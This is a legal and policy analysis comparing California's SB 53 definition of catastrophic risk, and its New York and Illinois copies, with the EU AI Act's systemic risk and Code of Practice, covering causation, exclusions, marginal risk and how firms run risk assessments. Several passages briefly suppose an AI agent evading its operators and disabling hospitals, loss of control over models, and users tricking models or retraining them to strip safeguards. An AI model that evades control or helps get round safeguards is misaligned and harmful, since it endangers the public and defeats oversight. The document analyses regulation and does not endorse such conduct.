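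The gap matters less for a model that can carry out whole attacks alone. Its developer has to consider the risk that someone will let it attack unsupervised, and safeguards against that would often stop supervised attacks too. The gap matters more for a model that cannot finish an attack alone but can greatly help a skilled hacker, for example by finding flaws in hospital software. Under SB 53, the developer could leave such help out of its catastrophic risk assessment, but it would have to include similar help with a biological weapon.

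### How the gap arose

Earlier California bills covered help with cyberattacks. The vetoed SB 1047 included damage from an attack on critical infrastructure if a model gave precise instructions for it. The July 2025 version of SB 53 listed the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" and did not require the model to act autonomously. The hospital attack would have been a listed event under that wording.

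The same version covered extortion, theft and any "serious or violent felony" (which in California includes arson and kidnapping) if the model acted with "limited human intervention". By September the legislature had removed the word "assist" and narrowed the felony category to murder and assault. It had also applied the human intervention condition to cyberattacks and tightened it from "limited" to "no meaningful" intervention.

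The Assembly committee's list of changes does not explain why the legislature removed help with cyberattacks from the bill. Legislators may have worried that the word "assist" could bring a lot of legitimate work into risk assessments, because security staff need much the same help to protect their systems. But the high severity thresholds already excluded most of that work, and the final law covers help with biological weapons even though vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge.

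Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, still described it in the older, broader terms at the hearing on 11 September, six days after the amendments. When a legislator asked him what the worst scenarios were, his examples included models that would make it "easier to shut down" banks or the power grid, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). A model that makes an attack easier is assisting someone, and the final text covers assistance only for CBRN weapons.

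The committee's analysis for the same hearing gives some support to a broader reading. It refers to models that can commit crimes because they operate with "minimal or no human prompting", which suggests that the law would still cover an attack with a little human involvement. This is the closest thing to an official interpretation, but it comes from legislative staff and does not discuss a person who directs an attack. No court or state agency appears to have interpreted the phrase.

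Legal and policy commentary mostly repeats or shortens the legal wording. Davis Wright Tremaine refers to an "unsupervised cyberattack", and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* to an "autonomous cyberattack". Both summaries imply that the definition leaves out supervised attacks, but neither discusses which attacks this excludes. The law firm Goodwin (2025) quotes the words "meaningful human oversight" without explaining them.

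Each developer must currently decide for itself what "meaningful" means, and California may not find out if a developer picks a definition that suits it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. New York is better able to settle the question because the office that will implement its law could define the word by rule. The rule would bind developers only in New York, but a company that publishes one framework for all three states would probably follow it everywhere.

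## The link between model and harm, and the exclusions

The American definition does not cover an event of a listed kind, even one that kills thousands of people, if the developer contributed too little to it. According to the text in AGORA's database, SB 53 counts a risk only if it is "foreseeable and material" and if the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm. It excludes risks from information that is already public, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. New York and Illinois copied both the causal wording and the exclusions.

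### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 defines a risk, so it can apply before anything has gone wrong. "Foreseeable" presumably means what a careful developer would anticipate, since otherwise a company could reduce its duties by not looking for risks. In negligence law, foreseeing the general kind of harm is usually enough. Under that standard, a developer that expects criminals to ask for help with pathogens could not ignore the risk just because it didn't guess which pathogen they would choose.

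"Material" is vaguer, and the statute gives no probability. In securities law, companies must disclose material facts to investors, and whether a possible event is material depends on both its likelihood and its size. By that test, a 1-in-1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths would surely be material. But a developer could also read "material" as "substantial" and leave out anything it considers improbable.

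To "materially contribute" to a harm, a model doesn't have to be the only cause, or even the main one. It is less clear whether a model meets this test if the attackers would have succeeded without it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem involving asbestos. A worker spends time at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company can say that the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure at its mine, yet some courts would hold all five liable. "Materially contribute" seems to allow the same approach, because it concerns what a model added, not whether the harm depended on it.

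Among the listed activities, "storage" covers a developer whose poor security lets a criminal group steal its model weights. "Development" covers accidents during training, before anyone outside the company has used the model. New York's repealed definition listed only "use, storage, or release", so a training accident would have been harder to fit under it.

### New York's repealed test

The repealed text from the New York State Senate required a developer's model to have "caused or materially enabled" a critical harm. Enabling a harm usually means making it possible, which is more than contributing to it. If a model shortened a weapons project by six months, but the project would have succeeded anyway, the model arguably contributed to the resulting attack without enabling it.

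When a person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities counted as a cause only if three further conditions were met:

- The activities were "a substantial factor in bringing about the harm".
- The person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
- Better design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

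The substantial-factor condition is close to SB 53's material contribution requirement. California's standard jury instructions describe a substantial factor as more than remote or trivial. The other two conditions go well beyond SB 53. Terrorist misuse of a popular model is foreseeable, but not probable for any particular model. Courts often use "probable consequence" loosely to mean something a reasonable person would expect, but even that is harder to show than foreseeability alone.

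The prevention condition meant that if a developer had taken every reasonable precaution, any misuse that still occurred was not a critical harm, however many people it killed. Under SB 53, the danger that remains after all precautions is still a catastrophic risk, and a large developer has to assess it.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into a well-defended company, steals a model's weights and uses the model to build a biological weapon that kills 200 people. SB 53 would cover this risk if the theft was foreseeable and the chance of it was more than trivial. Under the repealed New York test, the company could have argued that the theft was not a probable consequence of storing the weights or that no reasonable security would have stopped it, and either argument would have been enough to exclude the harm.

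New York's test was therefore harder to meet when a person did the harm, but the two laws differed much less when a model acted alone. The stricter test made more sense in its original setting, S6953-B, which banned some deployments and allowed fines of up to $30 million, because it would be harsh to punish a company for something it could not have prevented. The current laws mainly require developers to assess and describe risks, so a looser causal test burdens them less.

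The New York State Senate's current text drops these conditions but still lets a large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. This argument will rarely help, because the law penalizes missing or false documents, unreported incidents and failures to follow a framework, and most of these violations can occur without any harm.

### Information that is already public

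The exclusions were a late addition to SB 53. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized the July 2025 version, it listed none of them, although the causal words were already there. In September the committee listed the exclusions for public information and federal activity among the changes made "to address opposition concerns".

The public-information exclusion covers information a model outputs if people can also find it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (the broader class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models). If a model repeats a page from a chemistry textbook, any risk from that answer is not a catastrophic risk. The exclusion probably also covers a translation or short summary of the page.

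The harder case is a model that assembles scattered facts. Suppose everything a person needs to know to make a dangerous pathogen is public, but spread over forty articles in several languages, and some of the articles contradict each other. The model finds the articles, discards the mistakes, orders the steps and adapts them to the person's equipment. When a step fails, it identifies the cause.

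The exclusion probably doesn't apply, although a developer could argue that it does because every fact in the answer was public. Under the statute, the form of the information matters as well as its content, and nobody had published anything like this guide. The committee's explanation of the definition also weighs against the developer, because it contrasts a search engine with a model that can combine information and guide the user. The case against the exclusion is strongest for the troubleshooting, since no public document could respond to what went wrong in that person's laboratory.

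The exclusion covers only information, so it would not help if the model also ordered the materials or operated the equipment.

One weakness in the wording is that copies of a model's own answers could trigger the exclusion. If someone tricks a model into writing the guide and posts it on a website, other people can get it from a source that is not a foundation model. Read literally, the exclusion would then apply to every developer whose model gives a similar answer. A court could avoid this by treating the model as the true source of the post, but the statute doesn't specify how to trace where information came from, and tracing will become harder as models write more of the web's text.

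The vetoed SB 1047 had an earlier version of this exclusion, which applied to information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than the models the bill covered. The blog post *my takes on sb 1047* objected that supporters had overstated its protection, because a developer could still be liable for public information that an ordinary person could not access. SB 53 dropped the ordinary-person requirement, which helps developers when the information is in places that only specialists would search. But it also narrowed the exclusion by ruling out all foundation models as public sources, including smaller ones that could have counted under SB 1047.

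### Marginal risk

The exclusion reflects the view that a law on AI should deal with the danger that AI adds. Researchers call this marginal risk, meaning the risk with a model minus the risk in some baseline situation without it. If a group has a 2% chance of building a weapon using libraries and search engines, and a 3% chance with a model's help, the absolute risk with the model is 3% and the marginal risk is one percentage point.

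The idea entered SB 53 through *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned from experts after vetoing SB 1047. The report recommended that policymakers focus on whether models present risks beyond those society already accepts from earlier technologies, such as search engines. The Assembly committee quoted this recommendation and presented the definition of catastrophic risk as a way to carry it out.

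Developers can estimate marginal risk with an "uplift study", which compares how well people do a task with and without a model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that assessments of weapons and cyber risks typically compare a model's output with what people can find by searching the internet. This comparison is close to SB 53's baseline but doesn't match it exactly, because many search engines now put an AI-written summary above their results. If the group without the model can read those summaries, the study would understate the model's marginal risk as SB 53 defines it.

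Marginal risk makes less sense for scenarios in which a model escapes human control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that these scenarios have no baseline, because without AI there would be no model that could escape. The exclusion doesn't affect these scenarios because it applies only to information.

### Why another company's model does not count

If another company's model counted as a public source, the first developer to release a dangerous model would free all the others from assessing the same danger. Small increases would also be easy to overlook. Suppose the weapon-builders' chance of success starts at 2%, and ten successive models each raise it by half a percentage point. Each release looks nearly harmless compared with the one before it, but together they raise the chance to 7%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*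 warns of this pattern and finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

A baseline that includes competitors also gives companies an excuse for carelessness. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that if estimates accounted for the risk expected from rival systems, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

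The opposing argument is that a company gains little safety by withholding what people can already get elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which deals with models whose weights anyone can download, recommends comparing new releases with existing tools and closed models. It argues that the added risk is minimal if a release only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to obtain. But it accepts that a comparison on release day cannot settle how much harm will follow, because users can later retrain the model and weaken its protections.

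Williams and colleagues say the "available elsewhere" argument would hold for deliberate misuse only if attackers knew about the other model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both. They doubt the first two conditions and consider the third unlikely to hold. The argument is weaker still for accidents, because a second unsafe model exposes more users. These objections seem strong enough to justify SB 53's choice, although the law's baseline will look increasingly artificial as people come to rely on models for ordinary research.

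The blog post *marginal risk is bs* rejects the concept of marginal risk altogether, arguing that it justifies unacceptable risk-taking. Some arithmetic supports this concern. If three developers each had an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance would be 99.2%. Removing any one of them would still leave a 96% chance, so each could truthfully report a marginal risk of only about three percentage points. SB 53's exclusion doesn't permit this calculation, because it doesn't use other developers' models as the baseline.

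A developer might try to make the same comparison by arguing that its model did not "materially contribute" to an attack because a rival's model would have helped just as much. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the words "other than a foundation model" with almost no effect. But SB 53 doesn't stop a company from relaxing its safeguards when a competitor does. It requires a large developer to describe its approach to safeguards and follow it, and an approach that depends on competitors could satisfy both duties. According to Williams and colleagues, at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks had referred to comparisons with competitors' models by October 2025.

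### Lawful activity of the federal government

A developer that supplies the US military does not have to treat the military's lawful use of its model as a catastrophic risk. If a federal agency let a model attack an enemy's power grid without supervision and the attack caused $2 billion in damage, the event would fit the definition if not for this exclusion. The exclusion does not cover the same attack by a foreign military, or any use by state or local police.

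Many military uses would fall outside the definition anyway. If a model recommends bombing targets and officers review and approve each strike, no listed event has occurred, because the model has not helped with a CBRN weapon, acted without oversight or evaded control. Surveillance is even further from the definition, because reading messages does not kill anyone or destroy property. A program that read millions of private messages without legal authority would therefore fall outside the definition, even though it could not be excluded as "lawful".

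Accidents are the hardest cases. Suppose the military lawfully runs an AI agent on its own network, and the agent evades its operators and disables civilian hospitals. The developer could argue that the risk came from lawful federal activity. The better reading is probably that the risk came from the agent's escape, which no official authorized, but the statute does not settle this. A developer may also be unable to judge whether a classified operation is lawful.

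The committee gives no reason for this exclusion beyond the opposition's concerns. One likely reason is that states have very limited constitutional power to regulate the federal government's own operations. Another is that developers might have had to describe secret uses in documents for a state agency. The drawback is that the military may give a model access to weapons and networks that no ordinary customer has, and the state laws leave the danger from lawful uses of that access to federal oversight. But the exclusion will probably save developers little testing, because they would still need to check whether criminals could use the same model for harm such as attacking a power grid.

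### Harm in combination with other software

The exclusion for other software covers harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. The main definition already requires a material contribution, but from the developer's activities rather than from the model itself. Suppose a bank used a model to write customer letters, and a separate program in the same product let thieves empty its accounts. The exclusion would make clear that the model's presence in the product was not enough to meet the definition.

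The exclusion for harm to which the model did not materially contribute probably would not help the developer of an AI agent much. An agent combines a model, which selects actions, with ordinary software that carries them out. If the model directs an attack on a hospital and a standard networking tool delivers it, the tool does the immediate damage, but the model still contributes materially.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted wider protection for developers. In a joint letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in September 2025, they asked for a rule that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have "substantially modified". They argued that without this rule, it would be unclear who was accountable and companies would innovate less.

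The legislature did not adopt such a rule. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which suggests that a developer must consider what others will foreseeably do to the model after release. This matters most for a company that publishes its model's weights. If it can foresee that users will retrain the model to remove its safeguards, it cannot use the software exclusion to leave that danger out of its assessment.

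## What the EU means by systemic risk

The EU's definition of systemic risk contains no figures and no list of qualifying events. It consists of three conditions packed into one sentence, and a risk must meet all of them. Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, as it appears in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a systemic risk:

- is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models
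- has "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, one of five interests: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole
- "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the company that trains a model to the companies that build products on it and the organizations that use them.

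A systemic risk can exist before any harm has occurred. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and it sets no minimum for either.

The definition dates from 2024. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, mainly dealt with other matters, such as the start dates for the rules on high-risk AI systems. A European Commission summary updated that month still describes systemic risk in the original terms.

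### Specific to the most advanced capabilities

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. A few years ago, only the best models could write convincing propaganda in a dozen languages. Small models can now do it too, so on a strict reading the risk from such propaganda is no longer specific to high-impact capabilities and could fall outside the definition, even though more people can now cause the harm.

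The definition's scope depends on how strictly one reads "specific". A strict reading covers only risks that less advanced models do not pose, while a looser one also covers risks that advanced capabilities make considerably worse. The chairs of the Code of Practice, the independent experts who led its drafting, favor the strict reading. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called the link to frontier capabilities "the core component" of the definition and asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

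The AI Act's preamble fits the looser reading better. According to *Recital 110*, systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach", which implies that a weaker model can pose less of the same risk. But a recital can only help to interpret an article. Almost every risk also grows with capability, so under the looser reading the word "specific" would exclude very little.

### Impact on the market and spread

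Harm to health or rights can give a risk a "significant impact on the Union market," even if businesses lose no money. The phrase sounds economic, probably because the EU adopted most of the Act under its power to regulate the single market.

Recital 110's examples of systemic risk include major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, negative effects on democratic processes, and an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city". Harm to one city could therefore count as systemic, although the recital doesn't specify how many people must be affected.

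A model's reach can also make the impact significant. Suppose thousands of accounting firms rely on one model, and it makes the same tax error for all their clients. Article 3(65) does not list financial loss among its five interests, but the error could still fall within the definition because of the model's reach.

The condition about spread fits flaws that pass from a model into other companies' products. If forty vendors build hiring software on a biased model, all forty products may inherit the bias. The condition fits less well when a terrorist uses a chatbot to make a nerve agent, because the harm comes from one user and does not spread from company to company. One counterargument is that every product built on the model could give other terrorists the same help.

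### When harm to fundamental rights counts

To count as a systemic risk, a violation of fundamental rights must meet the same three conditions as any other risk. These conditions can exclude even a hiring model that rejects qualified people because of their ethnicity.

If one employer adapts a model for its own use and wrongly rejects 300 applicants, it has probably broken discrimination law. But this is not a systemic risk, because the impact is small and the fault does not spread. If the fault is in the original model and thousands of employers use products built on it, the impact and spread are probably both large enough to meet those parts of the EU's definition.

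The provider could still argue that older and weaker models discriminate in the same way, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), an analysis by the digital rights group Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, cites research which found that larger models could understand African-American English better and yet be more prejudiced against its speakers. This weakens the provider's argument, because a bias that grows with a model's sophistication is much easier to call specific to advanced capabilities. The finding concerns one form of prejudice, though, and a provider would need evidence about its own model.

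Sexual images of real people made without their consent are harder to classify as a systemic risk. Small, specialized image generators can produce them, so the strict reading would exclude them regardless of the number of victims.

### Classifying a model and identifying its risks

The Act uses "systemic risk" for both a category of models and the dangers their providers must assess. Article 51 determines which models belong to the category, and Article 55 requires their providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level".

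The Commission can designate a model below the computing threshold only if it finds, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) explains that these criteria include the model's size, training data, autonomy and reach. One benchmark for reach is 10,000 registered business users. A provider whose model qualifies because it has many customers must still work out which risks the model poses.

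In March 2025, eight of the Act's negotiators accused the Code's drafters of confusing these two steps. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) argued that capability is a test for classifying models, and that once a model is in the category, the provider must assess all the risks it poses to health, safety, rights and society, without first asking whether each is significant enough.

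The wording of Article 3(65) supports a strict reading, because it requires the risk itself to be specific to high-impact capabilities. But this reading makes little sense for a model that the Commission designates only because of its reach. If the model has no high-impact capabilities, none of its risks can be specific to them, so its provider would have no systemic risks to assess. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this, since the Act classifies the model as one "with systemic risk".

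*Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) gives a possible example in R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's statements suggested that it had trained R1 with less computing power than the EU threshold, but the Commission could still designate the model because of its number of users. Researchers and regulators had already raised concerns about how R1 handled privacy, bias and disinformation. The strict reading could exclude those risks, even though R1's reach would make them more serious. R1 may not be a clear example, however, because it performed nearly as well as some of the best models of the time.

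### The two tiers in the Code of Practice

The Code turns the definition into a procedure for the companies that sign it. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, divide systemic risks into two tiers. Signatories must always assess four "specified systemic risks":

- CBRN: enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to build or much more harmful
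- Loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure
- Harmful manipulation: enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting

Signatories assess any other risk only if they identify it as systemic. They start by listing risks that might qualify under the Code's five types, which match the interests in Article 3(65): public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must also draw on the Code's examples, which include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, harm to the environment, threats to democratic processes and concentration of power.

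The signatory then analyzes the nature and sources of each risk on its list. The Code treats the three conditions of Article 3(65) as "essential characteristics" and adds six "contributing characteristics" that make a risk more likely to be systemic. A risk has one of these six if it grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, develops quickly, triggers other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people or events cause disproportionate harm. A slow harm can still be systemic, because speed is only a contributing characteristic.

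Suppose a provider considers whether its chatbot could make lonely users emotionally dependent on it. Hundreds of millions of people may use the model, and other companies may build companion apps on it, so the impact could be large and could spread. But people have also become attached to much simpler chatbots. Two providers could therefore reach different conclusions and both say they had followed the Code. One might conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and stop assessing it, while the other might decide that its model's long memory and ability to detect moods create a danger that weaker models do not.

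A provider cannot drop harmful manipulation in this way, even if it thinks older models are nearly as persuasive. It may find that its model poses little risk, but only after assessing it. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, also reads the Code as saying that providers must always assess the four risks and are expected to identify others themselves.

The two tiers apply only to companies that signed the Code. Meta declined to sign, according to ALLAI, so it has to use the Act's definition. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence that they have complied with the Act.

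### The dispute over fundamental rights

The Code's ranking of risks to fundamental rights changed several times during drafting. Discrimination was on the compulsory list in the first two drafts, became optional in the third, and is in the second tier of the final Code.

| Version | Risks that signatories always had to assess | Other risks to fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Signatories could add others, such as large-scale loss of privacy |
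| Second draft, December 2024 | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Signatories had to consider them |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four, without discrimination | Optional, with discrimination now among them |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | Signatories must consider them, and assess any they identify as systemic |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* covered discrimination that came from a model's own tendencies, for example when many organizations used it to make important decisions about people. It left out deliberate misuse. The chairs chose the compulsory risks partly on practical grounds, such as whether international frameworks recognized a risk and whether the model's developer could assess it.

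In the third draft, the chairs justified the optional list by writing that its risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and its laws on online platforms and digital markets.

Critics attributed three other arguments to the draft's supporters. CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a letter from sixteen organizations and individuals, lists them:

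- Compliance would be easier if the Code followed the safety frameworks that many companies already used.
- Risks to rights arise more clearly in finished AI systems than in the models underneath.
- Systemic risks must result from high-impact capabilities.

In its analysis of the third draft, CDT found gaps in each of the other laws. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring, but a general chatbot that advised women to ask for lower salaries might not count as high-risk. Even where the rules apply, the company that builds the system only has to address risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users information, and it may be unable to correct a bias in someone else's model. The law on online platforms requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the digital markets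 law doesn't require any assessment of risks to rights.

These gaps are a good reason for wider duties, but they do not show that a particular risk meets the definition in Article 3(65). The argument about finished systems is also partly right, because whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on the employer's instructions and data as well as on the model. But only the developer can retrain the model, and CDT objected that the draft did not require developers to tell other companies how they looked for bias. Those companies would have had to manage a risk with little information about its source.

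The letter's signatories rejected the comparison with existing frameworks because, by their count, all but one of the company frameworks the chairs had cited failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. A Code that copied the companies' choice of risks would have the same gaps.

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues suspected commercial pressure. They reported that a participant at a workshop on the Code had called for lighter requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. They also pointed out that the Act's negotiators took most of Recital 110 from the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, which covers privacy, bias and discrimination.

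Some developers thought the compulsory list was already too demanding. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, commented on the third draft in *EU AI Act*. It objected that the listed risks would exclude smaller developers and researchers.

*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) was slightly less permissive than its critics suggested. It included a reminder that providers still had a duty to assess systemic risks even where there was no specific measure. But a company that wanted to ignore discrimination could have pointed to the word "optional".

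The final Code ended the distinction between "selected" and "other" risks. ALLAI, which had campaigned for the change, welcomed it and concluded that the Code no longer treated fundamental rights as secondary. This seems too generous, because signatories must now consider discrimination but can still decide that it is not systemic, which they cannot do with cyber offence. The chairs also kept the condition that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which was the main legal point in dispute.

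### Whether the term is too vague

Carey argues that the Act uses "systemic risk" mostly as a placeholder for what nobody yet knows about AI. In finance, the term refers to failures that spread from one institution to others until they endanger the whole system. The Act extends it to harm that arises when models interact with society, such as damage to democracy, which is much harder to measure or trace to a cause.

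He also calls the definition of high-impact capabilities circular, because it measures advanced models against the most advanced models. A developer cannot be sure where the line will be when its model is ready. The computing threshold is more definite, but he objects that it does not indicate which risks the law aims to prevent.

His most practical objection is that the companies creating the risks play a large part in defining them. They took part in drafting the Code, and they now decide which risks in the second tier are systemic. He expects them to prefer risks they can quantify and test, and gives the third draft's demotion of fundamental rights as an example. The final Code reversed part of that demotion, but the incentive remains, because a company can run a standard test of hacking skill much more easily than it can measure an effect on public debate.

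The EU's vague wording also has advantages, because it can cover dangers that its drafters did not foresee. Precise definitions leave gaps. California's law, for example, does not cover a ransomware attack that a criminal supervised. Carey himself does not argue that general-purpose AI should go unregulated.

Official guidance could remove some of the uncertainty. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, wrote in a note in the second draft that all providers must interpret systemic risk the same way, whether or not they sign the Code. It suggested that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines. The Commission also plans to review the Code at least every two years and could move more risks into the compulsory tier or explain what "specific" means.

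The question has become more pressing since August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers. A company might be fined for leaving out a risk that it sincerely believed was not systemic. The Commission might also struggle to penalize a company that left out an obvious danger if a plausible reading of the definition supported the omission.

### How the two definitions compare

The EU's definition covers more kinds of harm than the American one and more ways of causing it, but it is not broader in every respect.

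| | Catastrophic risk (California, New York, Illinois) | Systemic risk (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | "Significant impact on the Union market"; no figure and no single-incident rule |
| Kinds of harm | Death, serious injury and property damage | Harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, or an impact due to reach |
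| Route | Evading control, an unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime, or expert-level help with a CBRN weapon | Any route; the Code always requires assessment of four risks |
| Causation | The risk is foreseeable and material, and the developer's activities would materially contribute to the harm | The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, and its negative effects are actual or reasonably foreseeable |
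| Exclusions | Information already public, lawful federal activity, and harm combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute | AI systems exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes |

If a water company poisoned a town by following a model's faulty advice, the American definition would not cover the poisoning, because no listed event would have occurred. In the EU, the model's provider would have to consider this danger, because the Code gives major accidents as an example. The provider would then assess the danger if it thought the risk was specific to advanced capabilities. One reason to think so is that people might trust an advanced model with decisions they would never leave to a weaker one.

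The American definition can be wider than the EU's when older models already pose the same danger. Suppose a new model gives no more help with a nerve agent than last year's models did. California's exclusion for public information does not cover answers that people can get only from other foundation models, so the developer cannot rely on last year's models to claim the exclusion. On the strict reading of Article 3(65), an EU provider could argue that the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models. The Code rules out this argument for signatories by requiring them to treat CBRN risks as systemic, but other companies could still try it.

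The EU's definition also has a geographical limit that the American one lacks. An attack that killed 60 people in Brazil would exceed California's casualty threshold but might have no significant impact on the EU market. The limit will rarely change what a company tests, because a model that could help with an attack in Brazil could usually help with one in Europe.

American and EU law also treat military uses differently. The American exclusion covers only lawful activity of the federal government. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and it doesn't require the activity to be lawful. This exclusion applies to anyone, including foreign armies and private contractors, but it doesn't cover ordinary police work.

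The Act's military exclusion is of limited help to developers of general-purpose models, because it refers to AI systems, and a model sold to both the public and an army is not exclusively military. The model's provider is not responsible under the Act for the army's own targeting system, but it must still assess whether the model could help other customers carry out a cyberattack.

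## What firms must assess, and what they do assess

Suppose a company has trained a new model that is better than its earlier ones at biology, hacking and persuading people. The company is a large frontier developer under SB 53 and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. SB 53 requires the company to follow a safety procedure it wrote itself. The Code also leaves the company a lot of freedom, but it prescribes the steps and allows a release only if the company determines that the risks are acceptable.

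### The new model under SB 53

A company's own frontier AI framework must describe how it sets thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". These thresholds are levels of ability, not numbers of deaths. For biology, one company might choose the ability to guide a science graduate through making a known pathogen. Another might choose the ability to help a specialist design a new one, a threshold that fewer models would reach. Both choices appear to be lawful, because the text in AGORA's database allows several tiers of threshold but sets no minimum, and no state agency has to approve a company's thresholds.

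The figures of 50 people and $1 billion therefore affect testing only indirectly, because no test can measure how many people a model will kill. The company has to work out which abilities would make a disaster of that size a foreseeable and material risk, and then test for them.

SB 53 doesn't name any tests, but the framework must describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices. The company must also describe its use of outside assessors, but it could probably meet this duty while giving them a small role.

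If the model crosses a threshold, the company applies the safeguards in its framework and reviews whether they are adequate before deciding whether to release the model. Like New York's law, this one sets no level of remaining risk at which release is prohibited, but a company breaks the law if it releases a model that its framework promised not to release.

The company can change its promise, though. It has 30 days after a material change to the framework to publish the new version and a justification. It could apparently loosen a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one, and explain the change a few weeks later.

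By the day of release, the company must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put them in a "system card", which many developers already publish with a new model. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

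The company may also use the model internally for months before releasing it, for example to write code for the next model. Every three months, it sends a summary of the risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services. The company can change this schedule without the state's agreement, which it can't do in New York. California exempts these summaries from its public records law, so outsiders may never see them.

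### The new model under the Code

According to Samwald and colleagues, the Code's procedure has four steps: a signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyzes each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete this process before placing the model on the EU market and run lighter tests at chosen points during development.

The new model's skill at persuasion goes on the list automatically in the first step, because harmful manipulation is one of the four specified systemic risks. The company must then write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm. For manipulation, it might describe a foreign government using the model to talk privately with a million undecided voters in the week before an election.

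In the second step, the company gathers evidence from outside the model, such as research on past influence campaigns, and tests the model itself. The tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended exploration, since a fixed set of questions can miss unexpected abilities. The company then models how the scenario might unfold. Finally, it must estimate the probability and severity of the harm, which SB 53 does not require, and can do so in numbers or in words such as "unlikely" and "high".

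The third step depends on the kind of risk. For each specified systemic risk, Measure 4.1 requires the company to define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For any other systemic risk, such as discrimination, the company may use "other appropriate" criteria if tiers are unsuitable. A company could therefore accept that discrimination by its model is a systemic risk but judge it by a looser standard than hacking.

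METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes a measurable tier. A model reaches this cyber tier when it can solve hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, and do so half the time. Anyone with the challenges and some experts can check this. "Much more persuasive than a human" can't be measured in the same way until the company chooses an experiment and a margin.

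The company must also leave a safety margin. Testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, the model may improve when users give it new tools, and users may get around its safeguards. A company that took these uncertainties seriously would treat a new model scoring just below a tier as having reached it.

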